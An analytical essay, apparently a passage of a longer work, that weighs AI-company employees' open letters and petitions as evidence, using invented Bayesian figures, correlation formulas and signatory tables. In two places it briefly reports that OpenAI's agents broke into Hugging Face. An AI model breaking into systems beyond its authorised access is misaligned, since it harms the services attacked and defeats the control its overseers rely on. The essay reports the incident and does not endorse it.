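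As a rough test, suppose that 0.5% of a company's 1,100 employees sign a letter like *Right to Warn* if internal safety practice is materially worse than the company says, and 0.3% sign if it is not. An outsider would expect about 5.5 signatures in the first case and 3.3 in the second. Each signature has a likelihood ratio of 5 to 3, or 1.67, and each employee who did not sign has a ratio of 99.5 to 99.7, just below 1. The ratios for four signatures multiply to about 7.7, and those for the 1,096 employees who did not sign multiply to about 0.11. The combined ratio is about 0.85, which lowers an even chance that practice is worse to about 46%.

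These percentages are invented, and the multiplication assumes that people decide independently, which they do not. But the exercise shows why four signatures are not four times as persuasive as one. They are persuasive only if they are more than the outsider would expect from a company of that size anyway.

### Safety staff and everyone else

The "Pacing the Frontier" list gives an employer for every signatory and a job title for many, so an outsider can try to identify those who work on safety. Of the 867 named signatories, about 40 (about 5%) state a role in safety, alignment, preparedness (assessing catastrophic risks from a model) or a closely related area. They include Anca Dragan, the vice-president who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk.

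About 40 is a minimum, and probably far below the true number, because some signatories who worked on safety gave no title or one that doesn't show it. Korbak and Balesni worked on alignment and model monitoring at OpenAI, but both are listed as "Member of Technical Staff". Wang, who co-led a safety programme, is listed without a title, as is Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google, who wrote in his comment that he had dedicated his career to the safety and alignment of AGI. Almost half of the roughly 40 are at OpenAI and only a handful are at Anthropic, although Anthropic supplied nearly half of all signatories. This almost certainly reflects how the two companies' employees describe their jobs. Many Anthropic signatories give only the company's name or the generic "Member of Technical Staff", including Nicholas Joseph, who wrote in his comment that he leads pretraining, the stage at which Anthropic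 builds its base models.

At the other end, about a dozen named signatories state jobs in sales, customer accounts or recruitment. Several hundred engineers, researchers and managers fall between the two groups, and readers can't tell from the list how close their work is to safety testing.

The share of each company's safety staff who signed would be more useful than the company-wide rate, because it would show whether the people best placed to see the risks were more worried than their colleagues. If OpenAI had 100 safety staff, the 17 or so signatories who state such a role would be at least 17% of them, well above the company's rate. If it had 500, they would be about 3%, and the comparison would depend on how many of the unlabelled signatories also worked on safety. The companies do not publish these headcounts in a form that outsiders could use.

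Even a high rate among safety staff would not say much about internal safety practice, because the text makes no claim about it. The 70 public comments are better for this purpose, since their writers could say what they liked. Most are about the race between companies or the need for international agreement. A few do touch on practice:

- Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams at AI companies have to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks.
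- Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, wrote that he had seen how the pace puts pressure on companies "to cut corners on safety".
- Grace Atwood, another Anthropic employee, described safety as getting brief, well-meant attention before everyone returns to the race.
- Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, thought competition led all the companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks.

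Perez's comment is the most informative of the four because he leads the kind of team he describes. Wolverton writes that it "feels like" this is so, which may be an impression any reader of the news could share. None of the four accuses a particular company, and Hadfield added that he did not think the current pace was yet dangerous. Still, an outsider learns more about internal practice from Perez's two sentences than from the difference between 1,134 signatures and 1,324. His sentences are weak evidence that safety teams are short of time, and they support a claim about the whole industry better than one about Anthropic.

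### What the executives' names change

The statement's website lists the most senior signatories first, with Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta near the top. OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer also signed on the first day, and Notebookcheck reported two days later that DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had joined them. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, and noted that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed.

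The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatures of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive are better evidence for this claim than hundreds of others, because a company's leaders know directly what they believe, while a recruiter or a network engineer can only report what they have heard. Their signatures are close to conclusive evidence that they hold this belief, but not that it is right.

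Executives' signatures weaken a document as evidence about internal safety practice. A chief executive will not normally sign an accusation against his own company, so an outsider who sees the signature of Anthropic's chief executive can infer that the text contains nothing very damaging to Anthropic.

Signing is also less risky for other employees when management has signed. Signing a protest against management can damage an employee's career, or at least lead to an awkward meeting, so the signature is good evidence of conviction. Signing alongside the chief executive carries little risk and might even win some favour. Suppose, for illustration, that without management's support 10% of worried employees would sign and 1% of unworried ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. A signature would then raise an even chance that the signer is worried to about 91%. If management's support raises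 those figures to 20% and 8%, the list gets longer, but the ratio falls to 2.5 and a signature raises an even chance only to about 71%.

How far this happened is hard to establish because the website orders names by seniority, not by time of signing. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies after it had gone live. By the end of that first day, 330 OpenAI employees had signed, 84% of the 394 on the list by October. OpenAI's formal endorsement therefore cannot explain most of its employees' signatures, though the names of its chief scientist and chief research officer may explain some.

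Staff at Google and Meta signed with less public support from their employers than staff at Anthropic. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that she had signed in a personal capacity, and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta added that he did not speak for the company. Signatures from Google and Meta may therefore be stronger evidence of personal conviction than those from Anthropic. The difference is probably small, because vice-presidents at both companies also signed, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had recently called for an international body to set standards for new models.

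The endorsements are evidence about the companies themselves. OpenAI wrote that the world would at some point need to pace AI progress if development accelerated enough, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed to the signatures of its chief executive, co-founders and senior staff. Altman made a similar argument in a podcast interview the day the statement came out.

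This is good evidence of what the companies were willing to say in public in July 2026, and weaker evidence of what they would do. The request was to the government and required no sacrifice from the companies at the time. They also had a commercial reason to make it, since an international arrangement would slow a company's rivals as much as the company itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' leaders as agreeing that a slowdown may soon be needed but that no single developer is in a position to slow down alone.

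When OpenAI later said it strongly agreed with the dismissed researchers' recommendations, Mowshowitz observed that it would have said so either way. He wanted the company to show, by giving something up, that staff could speak without harming their careers. By the same standard, outsiders should give the July endorsements little weight until a company makes a sacrifice to act on them, for example by accepting outside checks on a training run when its competitors face none.

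### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI had about 770 employees when its board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and 747 of them had signed the staff letter by the end of the following Monday. Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024) said that virtually every employee had signed and that this letter, unlike others about AI, got results. Altman returned within days. No other collective statement by AI company staff has come near this 97% participation rate.

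The signatories wrote that the board's handling of the dismissal had jeopardised their work and undermined the company's mission, and that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI. They threatened to resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, and said Microsoft had assured all of them of jobs there. They wrote nothing about how the company handled safety, apart from a line about OpenAI's safety and governance work shaping global norms.

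Most signatories could judge the board's conduct that weekend because they lived through it, but few could judge whether the directors had good reason to act. The directors had said publicly only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. The 747 signatures are very weak evidence about the board's reasons, because staff would have signed in about the same numbers if those reasons had been excellent but nobody had explained them.

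Many signatories also owned equity in OpenAI, and investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. A mass departure would have wrecked that sale. Even a signatory who thought the board had a point had a strong financial reason to want the crisis over and Altman back.

Pressure from colleagues was another reason to sign, and Sutskever had reportedly felt it too. In December a current employee told Business Insider that long-serving staff, who had the most equity to lose, had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on the Sunday night urging them to sign. One unnamed person's account is weak evidence, but the number of signatories makes it plausible. When 700 people in a company of 770 have signed, colleagues can work out who the other 70 are. Signing is then safer than refusing, although in most protests signing is the riskier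 choice.

The letter is strong evidence that most staff wanted Altman back. Even if a third of the 770 signatories had signed only because of money or pressure, about 500 would have meant it. But the letter provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's safety practice was good.

Later events fit that reading. Axios wrote in June 2024 that continuing dissent among employees suggested the company was less united than the letter had made it seem. Four current employees signed *Right to Warn* less than seven months after the staff letter. If they were at OpenAI in November, most of them probably signed that letter too, since 97% of the staff did. They could have wanted Altman to stay and still objected to the company's contracts.

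### People who did not sign

Company defenders often cite the employees who did not sign a letter or filing, who always outnumber those who did. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff did not sign "Pacing the Frontier", and more than 99% did not sign *Right to Warn*.

How much a missing signature shows depends on the participation rate. Suppose that 20% of employees who agree with a statement sign it, and 1% of those who disagree. A missing signature then has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 99 for agreement, or about 0.81, which lowers a 50% chance that the person agrees to about 45%. When only a few percent of staff sign a statement, a particular person's absence is almost no evidence that they disagree. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is on the list that akrolsmir saved, though both had publicly supported the idea and Altman's company endorsed the text.

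A missing signature becomes more informative as the share of employees who sign approaches 100%. In November 2023, perhaps 99% of OpenAI employees who wanted Altman back signed, as did perhaps 60% of those who sided with the board. If so, a supporter of the board was 40 times as likely not to sign as a supporter of Altman. But only about 23 people did not sign, and some of them may have been on leave, ill or asleep in another time zone. An outsider who knew their names could learn something about a few individuals but almost nothing about the company.

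Missing signatures from a group can be informative even when one person's missing signature is not. Suppose 90% of a company's employees signed a letter, but only five members of a nine-person team did. If team members were as likely to sign as everyone else, the chance of five or fewer signatures would be less than 1%, so an outsider could reasonably suspect that something about the team was different. The evidence is weaker if the outsider checked many teams to find an unusual one.

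Mowshowitz noticed a gap of this kind in "Pacing the Frontier". The day after publication, xAI, which had by then become part of SpaceX, was the only major American developer conspicuously missing. At OpenAI's LinkedIn-based rate, 1,000 employees would produce about 33 signatures, so chance does not explain an absence. The organisers may have had no contacts there, or xAI's staff may have feared management's reaction or disagreed with the letter. A lack of contacts would be no evidence about xAI's safety practice, while fear would be some evidence of how it treats employees who object, but an outsider can't tell which applies from the list alone.

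A better-founded inference is that fear of OpenAI probably did not keep most of the other staff from signing. The list grew slowly after July. Staff had little to fear from signing once the company had endorsed the statement, yet only 64 more had done so by October. Indifference, disagreement and fading attention to the news are all more likely reasons.

The dismissals of autumn 2026 may make employees' silence harder to interpret in future. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all signed "Pacing the Frontier", as had hundreds of colleagues who kept their jobs. The three claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but OpenAI said that its staff debate safety every day, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Mowshowitz noted that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals, while most people outside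 the company who discussed them believed the researchers.

Staff could have kept that silence because they were frightened, because they knew facts that supported OpenAI but could not disclose them, or because lawyers had told everyone to keep quiet. The silence is therefore slight evidence of fear at most. If the next petition collects 50 signatures at OpenAI, compared with 394 for this one, the company may attribute the drop to contentment and its critics may attribute it to intimidation. The lower number would be consistent with both explanations.

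## Whether the signatories are independent and disinterested

Thirteen signatures are as informative as thirteen witnesses only if each signatory reached a view separately. People who have read the same leaked documents, worked from the same draft or talked to the same friends tend to be right or wrong together, so each extra name adds less evidence than the one before. Signatories may also gain or lose money, a job or a reputation by signing, which affects how much outsiders should trust them.

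### Counting independent witnesses

A formula from survey statistics converts a group whose views are correlated into an effective number of independent signatories, meaning the number of wholly independent witnesses who would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of signatories and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two signatories' judgements, which is 0 when their judgements are unrelated and 1 when one person simply repeats the other. If a single judgement has a variance (a measure of its typical error) of σ², the average of m independent judgements has a variance of σ²/m. When every pair in a group of n has correlation ρ, the average has a larger variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the number of independent judgements whose average would be as precise as that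 of the n correlated ones.

| ρ | 13 signatories count as | 1,134 signatories count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 1,134 | None |
| 0.05 | 8.1 | 19.7 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If ρ is the correlation between any two signatories' judgments, the effective number of independent witnesses never exceeds 1/ρ, however long the list grows. At ρ = 0.3, the thirteen people who signed *Right to Warn* count as about 2.8 independent witnesses, and the 1,134 on the first-day list for "Pacing the Frontier" count as about 3.3.

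Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for some claim. Thirteen independent signatures would have a combined ratio of about 10.7 and raise an even chance to 91%. If the signatures are correlated and count as only 2.8 independent ones, the ratio is about 1.7 and the chance rises to 63%. At the same correlation, 1,134 signatures would raise it to 65%. If all 1,134 were independent, the combined ratio would be a number with about ninety digits, which is implausibly strong evidence for a petition to provide.

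This simplified model gives every pair of signatories the same correlation. Nobody has measured that correlation for any of these statements, so 0.3 is only an example. The relevant correlation is also between people's errors. Two employees who each find the same clause in their own contracts agree because the clause is there, whereas two who heard about a rushed safety test from the same colleague will both be wrong if the colleague was. The same group may therefore be close to independent on contracts but far from independent on testing.

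Adding employers to a list of signatories helps more than adding names. For a very large group, the effective number of independent witnesses is about 1 divided by the average correlation between pairs. If the correlation is 0.3 between colleagues and 0.1 between people at different companies, a large group drawn equally from four companies has an average correlation of 0.15 and counts as about 6.7 witnesses. The same number of people from one company would count as about 3.3.

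This partly supports Tyler Johnston, a watchdog founder, who told Fortune it was "striking" that staff from so many companies agreed. But many of these people have worked together before. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on controlling very capable AI, is now at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda went from Anthropic to Google DeepMind. The views of staff at different companies may therefore be almost as correlated as the views of staff at the same company.

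In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved a result, now called the jury theorem, that gives a mathematical basis for the idea that large numbers of people are unlikely to be wrong. The theorem assumes that voters choose between two answers, judge independently, and are each right with the same probability above one half. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 77% with thirteen and about 98% with 101.

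The gain from adding voters shrinks or disappears when their judgments are not independent. If everyone copies one person who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, however many people vote. Adding independent voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is more often wrong than right. With thirteen such voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 23% of the time. This could happen on questions about things most employees cannot observe, such as why a board acted as it did.

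An open letter differs from a vote because it records only the people who said yes. The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 came closest to a vote, with 97% of employees signing, but colleagues were phoning one another to ask for signatures, so their judgements were far from independent.

### The same people on several statements

Several people signed more than one of the 2024 and 2025 statements. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists the people who offered the amicus brief. Four of them, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, are also among the seven who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by name. The table adds the SB 1047 letter, the letter to the attorneys general and the July 2026 list that akrolsmir saved. It covers everyone named on *Right to Warn*, the other former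 OpenAI employees who signed both of the April 2025 statements, and Todor Markov, a researcher who had moved to Anthropic. A question mark means that press reports leave it unclear whether the person signed.

| Signatory | *Right to Warn*, June 2024 | SB 1047 letter, Sept 2024 | Amicus brief, April 2025 | Letter to attorneys general, April 2025 | Employer on "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
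| Daniel Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Jacob Hilton | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | – |
| William Saunders | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Anthropic |
| Carroll Wainwright | Yes | ? | Yes | No | – |
| Daniel Ziegler | Yes | ? | No | No | Anthropic |
| Neel Nanda | Yes | ? | No | No | Google |
| Ramana Kumar | Yes | ? | No | No | – |
| Steven Adler | Not by name | ? | Yes | Yes | – |
| Gretchen Krueger | Not by name | ? | Yes | Yes | – |
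| Girish Sastry | Not by name | ? | Yes | Yes | – |
| Todor Markov | Not by name | ? | Yes | No | Anthropic |

The William Saunders at Anthropic is probably the same man, but only the name connects them.

Excluding the SB 1047 letter, former OpenAI staff and the named *Right to Warn* signatories put 29 named signatures on these statements from 2024 and 2025, but those signatures came from only 20 people. The true overlap may be larger, because some of the six anonymous *Right to Warn* signatories could have signed later statements by name. A second signature from the same person does not add a second witness, though it shows that the belief lasted, and the later document may cover something new.

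The April 2025 statements are linked by more than shared signatories. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, filed the motion for the twelve former employees, and Goldman noted that he also signed the letter to the attorneys general less than two weeks later. That letter, *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), cites the motion in a footnote. Lessig had also publicly backed SB 1047 in 2024, according to Axios. These links don't count against the arguments in either document, but an outsider should treat the two as closely related.

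The letter to the attorneys general also shows how former insiders can end up relying on public sources. Ten people who had worked at OpenAI signed it. They write that OpenAI's testing has "reportedly" become less thorough, which suggests they learned this from the news. According to the signature block, Page Hedley left in 2018, Nisan Stiennon left in 2020, and nobody on the list stayed beyond 2024. Hedley and Stiennon can explain what OpenAI promised in its early years, which matters to the letter's main argument, but they cannot have watched the company test its recent models.

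### The letter on SB 1047

The employees who supported SB 1047 came from companies on both sides of the argument. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the bill would have required safety tests from companies building models that cost more than $100 million to train. The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place.

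Insiders are well placed to judge whether such testing is feasible. An engineer who has tested a model knows how long it takes and how much it delays a release, while a legislator mostly has to rely on what the company says. OpenAI opposed the bill because it expected the law to slow innovation, and Digital Trends quotes its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as preferring federal policy to "a patchwork of state laws". This does not contradict the signatories' claim, since a feasible test can still take time. But their letter weakens any argument that the requirements were technically unrealistic.

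Some signatures are stronger evidence than others. Tech.co repeats the San Francisco Standard's count of 37 signatories who worked for companies that opposed the bill, with 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These 37 publicly contradicted their employers' position, though some may have signed anonymously. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took less of a risk, because the company's chief executive had written in August to approve of changes to the bill, with some reservations. Rob Keele, head of legal at xAI, also signed, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill.

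The 37 signatures are good evidence that people at three companies thought testing was practical and wanted the law to require it, but only weak evidence that those companies were testing badly. An employee of a careful developer might want the law to bind its less careful rivals, and the 19 signatures from Google DeepMind do not suggest that its testing was worse than Meta's. The signatories could also expect to benefit from the bill's protections for whistleblowers.

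Kokotajlo and Saunders had already written jointly to the governor and legislative leaders in August, criticising OpenAI for opposing the bill. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position. Their names on the September letter therefore gave the governor little new information, unlike the names of the 15 current OpenAI employees. Gavin Newsom's veto of the bill on 29 September, after heavy industry lobbying, is not evidence about whether the signatories were right.

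### Organising across companies

By 2026, employees of competing companies were organising together. In September The Irish Times reprinted a New York Times report in which a dozen employees described office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Nine people told the reporters that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met to discuss what to do after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Many of them agreed that the companies were building AI too quickly.

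The same report covers the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who accused his company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In an Anthropic group chat, one employee wrote that this was "what we've all been saying", and another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public". Within days, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind also voiced concerns. All four names were already on the July list for "Pacing the Frontier", so treating their comments as coming from four new witnesses would count the same people twice.

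Steele, Hubinger and Kirsch may have spoken because Coxon had gone first, but they probably already held their beliefs, as the group chat suggests. Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, said people had kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming too alarmist or extreme. If he is right, earlier statements understated how worried staff were, and the September comments showed that speaking had become easier. ControlAI lobbies for AI regulation, so Leahy had reason to prefer this explanation to the possibility that staff were simply following one another.

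Two days after Coxon's announcement, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, publicly announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had started as a small unofficial project. Its founders wanted stricter safeguards and a way for staff to act together to make a company keep its safety promises. Mishkin encouraged people thinking of resigning to ask what leverage they would have if they stayed.

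If the organisers of a coalition like this write the text, choose the date and recruit through their own contacts, the number of signatures depends partly on how many people they know. But members who compare notes with people at other companies learn more about the industry than any of them would alone. Outsiders then get fewer independent witnesses, but better-informed ones. That is probably worthwhile for a detailed complaint, because the coalition can collect documents and check one account against another. It is mostly a loss for a general letter, which makes no use of the extra knowledge. Two people told the reporters that some workers joked they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

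Employees talk to one another but still disagree seriously in the comments that akrolsmir saved. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", while Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly planned attempt could do more harm than good. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China on safety, but Alex Zhao of OpenAI saw an arms race with China as the main danger. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". Signatories clearly agree less about what to do next than a shared text suggests.

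Comments based on people's own work come closest to independent testimony. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that he had written his own code a year earlier and now gave high-level instructions to Claude, the company's model. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining there, wrote that models did more of his team's work every month. Together, these accounts support the claim that the companies are moving towards automated AI research. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the Hugging Face break-in as a warning sign, but he could have learned about it from the news.

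### Money, rivals and grievances

Most signatories have some interest in the subject, and often several that conflict. Equity usually gives former employees a reason not to damage the company. Markov told Goldman that "a large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity" and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, so it would be odd for him to support Musk's side only for gain.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because Markov would lose the money only if Musk won, and one declaration by a former employee probably changed the chance of that very little. The expected cost of signing was therefore much smaller than the savings at stake. He also worked at Anthropic, and if he held equity there, as start-up employees often do, harm to OpenAI might have made up for some of his loss, though outsiders can't tell how much.

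Current employees have a similar reason for caution. When the New York Times described the employees' chats, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public within a year, so staff who called for a slowdown were asking for something that could reduce their own wealth. But one signature would hardly move a share price, so the more immediate risk was displeasing a manager.

OpenAI responded to the brief partly by saying that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit, like its rival Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The implied criticism is that they objected at OpenAI to something they accepted from their new employer. Hedley and colleagues answer a similar objection in their letter. They argue that OpenAI had promised a higher standard and had benefited from its charitable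 status, not that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly. This is a reasonable reply because the dispute was about whether OpenAI could abandon its own commitments.

It also matters when a signatory joined a rival. Markov already worked at Anthropic when he made his declaration, so his employer's interest could have influenced him. Ziegler signed *Right to Warn* as a former OpenAI employee, with no other frontier developer listed beside his name, and is listed under Anthropic two years later. The later job could have influenced him only if he was already hoping for it.

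An outsider who distrusts employees of rivals can also leave them out. At ρ = 0.3, the brief's twelve signatories count as about 2.8 independent witnesses, and removing three leaves nine who count as about 2.6. OpenAI's point about Anthropic therefore does little to weaken the brief as a whole, unless only the Anthropic signatories had first-hand knowledge of a particular claim.

Earlier commitment to a view about AI risk is harder to correct for, because it affects most of the signatories. According to Goldman, most of the eleven other former employees in the brief had worked in AI safety and alignment research or in policy. They know more about safety than most of their colleagues and have thought longer about what could go wrong. Many probably joined because they already considered the technology dangerous, which makes them more likely to see an ambiguous decision as reckless. Because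 they share this outlook, their judgements are more correlated, even if they have never met.

A grievance can have a similar effect. Markov said he concluded that Altman had lied about the exit agreements and was therefore probably lying about other important matters, including the company's commitment to its charter. The inference is reasonable, but it means one experience accounts for his views on several subjects. The *Right to Warn* signatories had a personal stake in the contracts they criticised, but that doesn't make their complaint false, and people usually read a contract more carefully when it applies to them.

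### Costly signatures

A signature is better evidence of sincerity if the signatory expected signing to hurt them and someone without the belief wouldn't have accepted that harm. An OpenAI employee who publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024 risked annoying the people who decided promotions, and somebody who didn't care about the bill had no reason to take that risk. Someone who has left OpenAI can criticise it with little risk, and doing so might even help them in parts of the field where its critics are popular. Markov and Ziegler both found work at another leading developer.

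Before any of these letters appeared, Kokotajlo put his earned equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in the spring of 2024. By June the company had promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses, so signing *Right to Warn* was less risky. His earlier refusal is therefore better evidence than his signature that he meant what he said.

Even a completely sincere signature has limited value as evidence if the signatory's belief is unreliable. Suppose that 60% of employees with a strong interest in AI risk would believe that their company's safety practice was worse than the company says if this were true, and that 40% would believe it even if it were false. A signature that proved the belief beyond doubt would then have a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5.

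Real signatures fall short of that figure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of the believers sign, and signing is so easy that 5% of the others sign too, as a favour to a friend or out of resentment. Then 8% of the whole group sign if practice is worse and 7% if it is not, a ratio of about 1.14, which raises an even chance to 53%. If the consequences of signing are serious enough that only 0.5% of the others sign, the ratio is about 1.44 and the chance rises to 59%. The chance cannot rise above 60%, however serious the consequences.

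A signature can be stronger evidence when the signatory's beliefs respond more to the facts. If 30% of employees with no earlier interest in AI risk would come to believe that safety practice was worse when it was, and only 10% when it was not, a sincere signature from one of them could have a likelihood ratio of up to 3. So a signature from someone who usually disagrees with such letters is more informative than another from someone who signs them all.

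Joshua Achiam of OpenAI is the best example of a signatory of "Pacing the Frontier" who did not sign out of a habit of signing critical letters. Two years earlier he had attacked *Right to Warn*. He commented that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive", but that some AI capabilities "may justify pacing at this point". His signature is better evidence than most that the case for preparing such tools had become persuasive inside OpenAI. He did not comment on how the company tested its models.

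## What anonymity adds and takes away

Six of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 withheld their names. Four of them worked at OpenAI at the time and two had left. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, and the only named signatory who still worked at a frontier AI company was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All six anonymous signatories were in that group, including all four current employees. If six of the eleven had withheld their names at random, all four current employees would have been among them about 5% of the time. People who still depended on the company for a salary were probably more reluctant to be named.

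Without anonymity the letter would probably have had seven signatories. At the correlation of 0.3 between signatories' judgements from the earlier example, seven people count as 2.5 independent witnesses and thirteen as 2.8, so by that measure the six anonymous people add about a third of a witness. They matter mainly because four of them could see what OpenAI was doing at the time. The five former OpenAI employees who gave their names could report only on the period before they left.

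### Who withheld a name

The share of anonymous signatories varies a lot between statements.

| Statement | Signatories | Anonymous | What readers learn about an anonymous signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Right to Warn*, June 2024 | 13 | 6 (46%) | Employer, and whether the person still works there |
| SB 1047 statement, Sept 2024 | 113 to about 120 | Some | – |
| Amicus brief, April 2025 | 12 | 0 | – |
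| "We Will Not Be Divided", Feb 2026 | Over 450 at first | About half | Employer |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 on the day | 267 (24%) | Employer |
| Letter by dismissed researchers, Oct 2026 | 3 | 0 | – |

Everyone who had already left or lost their job signed the brief or the October letter by name. Court filings also leave less room for anonymity. The federal appellate rules require anyone who files an amicus brief to state their identity and their interest in the case, and trial judges tend to expect the same. The employees of rival companies who backed Anthropic in court in March 2026 signed in a personal capacity, according to Fortune (2026).

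A statement can also be entirely anonymous. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*, reported on a letter to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, signed anonymously by a thousand or more employees.

Named and anonymous signatures are harder to separate than the table suggests. The copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list that akrolsmir saved seems to count as named several people who appear under a single word, including "Moye" and "Jun" at Google and "Shu" at Anthropic. A stranger could not easily trace any of them. "Roon", listed as a member of technical staff at OpenAI, comments on AI under that pseudonym and has many readers, who know his opinions and record even if they do not know his legal name. The pseudonym may be more useful than his real name for judging his signature.

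### What readers lose

An anonymous entry on the "Pacing the Frontier" list consists of the word "Anonymous" and an employer. It omits the person's job, team, length of service and access to internal information. *Right to Warn* also lists whether the person had left the company, but its four anonymous current OpenAI employees could have been safety researchers, lawyers or salespeople.

Leaving out a signer's job title can make a signature much weaker evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that safety staff make up a tenth of a company, and that 30% of them would sign a critical letter if testing was worse than the company says and 15% if it was not. A signature from a known member of the safety staff then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises an even chance to 67%. Suppose that 10.5% and 10% of other employees, who know little about testing, would sign in the same two cases. An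 anonymous signature could come from either group. Across the whole company, about 12.5% of employees would sign in the first case and 10.5% in the second, a ratio of about 1.19, which raises an even chance only to 54%. These figures are invented, like the others, but the loss is large for any figures in which a few people know much more than the rest.

Names also let readers find out what else a signatory thinks. Nanda could explain publicly that his signature was not a complaint about his own employer. If one of the four anonymous current OpenAI employees held a similar view, readers could not know, and would probably count that person as a critic of OpenAI. Ethan Perez's comment about safety teams having to "sprint" would be much weaker evidence if it came from an unnamed Anthropic employee, who might only be repeating a colleague's complaint.

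Anonymity also makes it impossible to measure exactly how many people signed more than one statement. "We Will Not Be Divided" had nearly 900 signatories from Google and OpenAI by 10 March 2026, and 521 people from the same two companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of its first day. Together, the two lists could represent anywhere from about 900 to about 1,420 people. Comparing the named entries would narrow that range, but nobody can match one anonymous entry with another.

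Organisers could recover much of this without publishing names, by adding a category such as "safety team" or "more than three years at the company". If readers trust the check, an anonymous signature from the safety team has the same likelihood ratio as a named one in the calculation above. But such details can identify people. If Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of OpenAI's AGI safety staff was right, a label for that group would have narrowed the possible signatories from more than a thousand to about 16, and a starting year might have narrowed them to one or two. The people with the most valuable knowledge tend to work in small groups, which makes them the easiest to identify.

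### How organisers check people they do not name

Under verified anonymity, an organiser confirms that a signatory works where they say but does not publish the name. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" used such an arrangement. Axios reported that they verify signatures, let signatories remain anonymous, and say they are unaffiliated with any AI company or political group. According to the FAQ for the letter, the process works roughly like this:

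1. An employee submits personal details and evidence of employment, and chooses whether to appear by name.
2. The organisers check the employment. Only one of them has access to the personal details.
3. The public list gains a name or an anonymous entry.
4. The organisers delete the personal data within 24 hours.

Deleting signatories' data protects them better than promising secrecy, because nobody can steal data that the organisers no longer hold, and a court cannot order them to hand it over. Verifying signatories may still leave traces. An organiser who sends a link to a work address can be fairly sure that the signatory controls it, but the message also passes through the employer's servers, where the employer may be able to read it.

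Deletion also makes later checks harder. Once the data are gone, the organisers cannot tell whether a new anonymous signatory has signed before. Someone could sign anonymously one week and by name the next, after a few colleagues had done so, and be counted twice. This probably does not matter much. If 5% of the 225 or so anonymous entries were repeats when the list stood at 450, the true total would be about 439. That difference is too small to change a reader's mind, though repeats would matter more on a list of thirteen.

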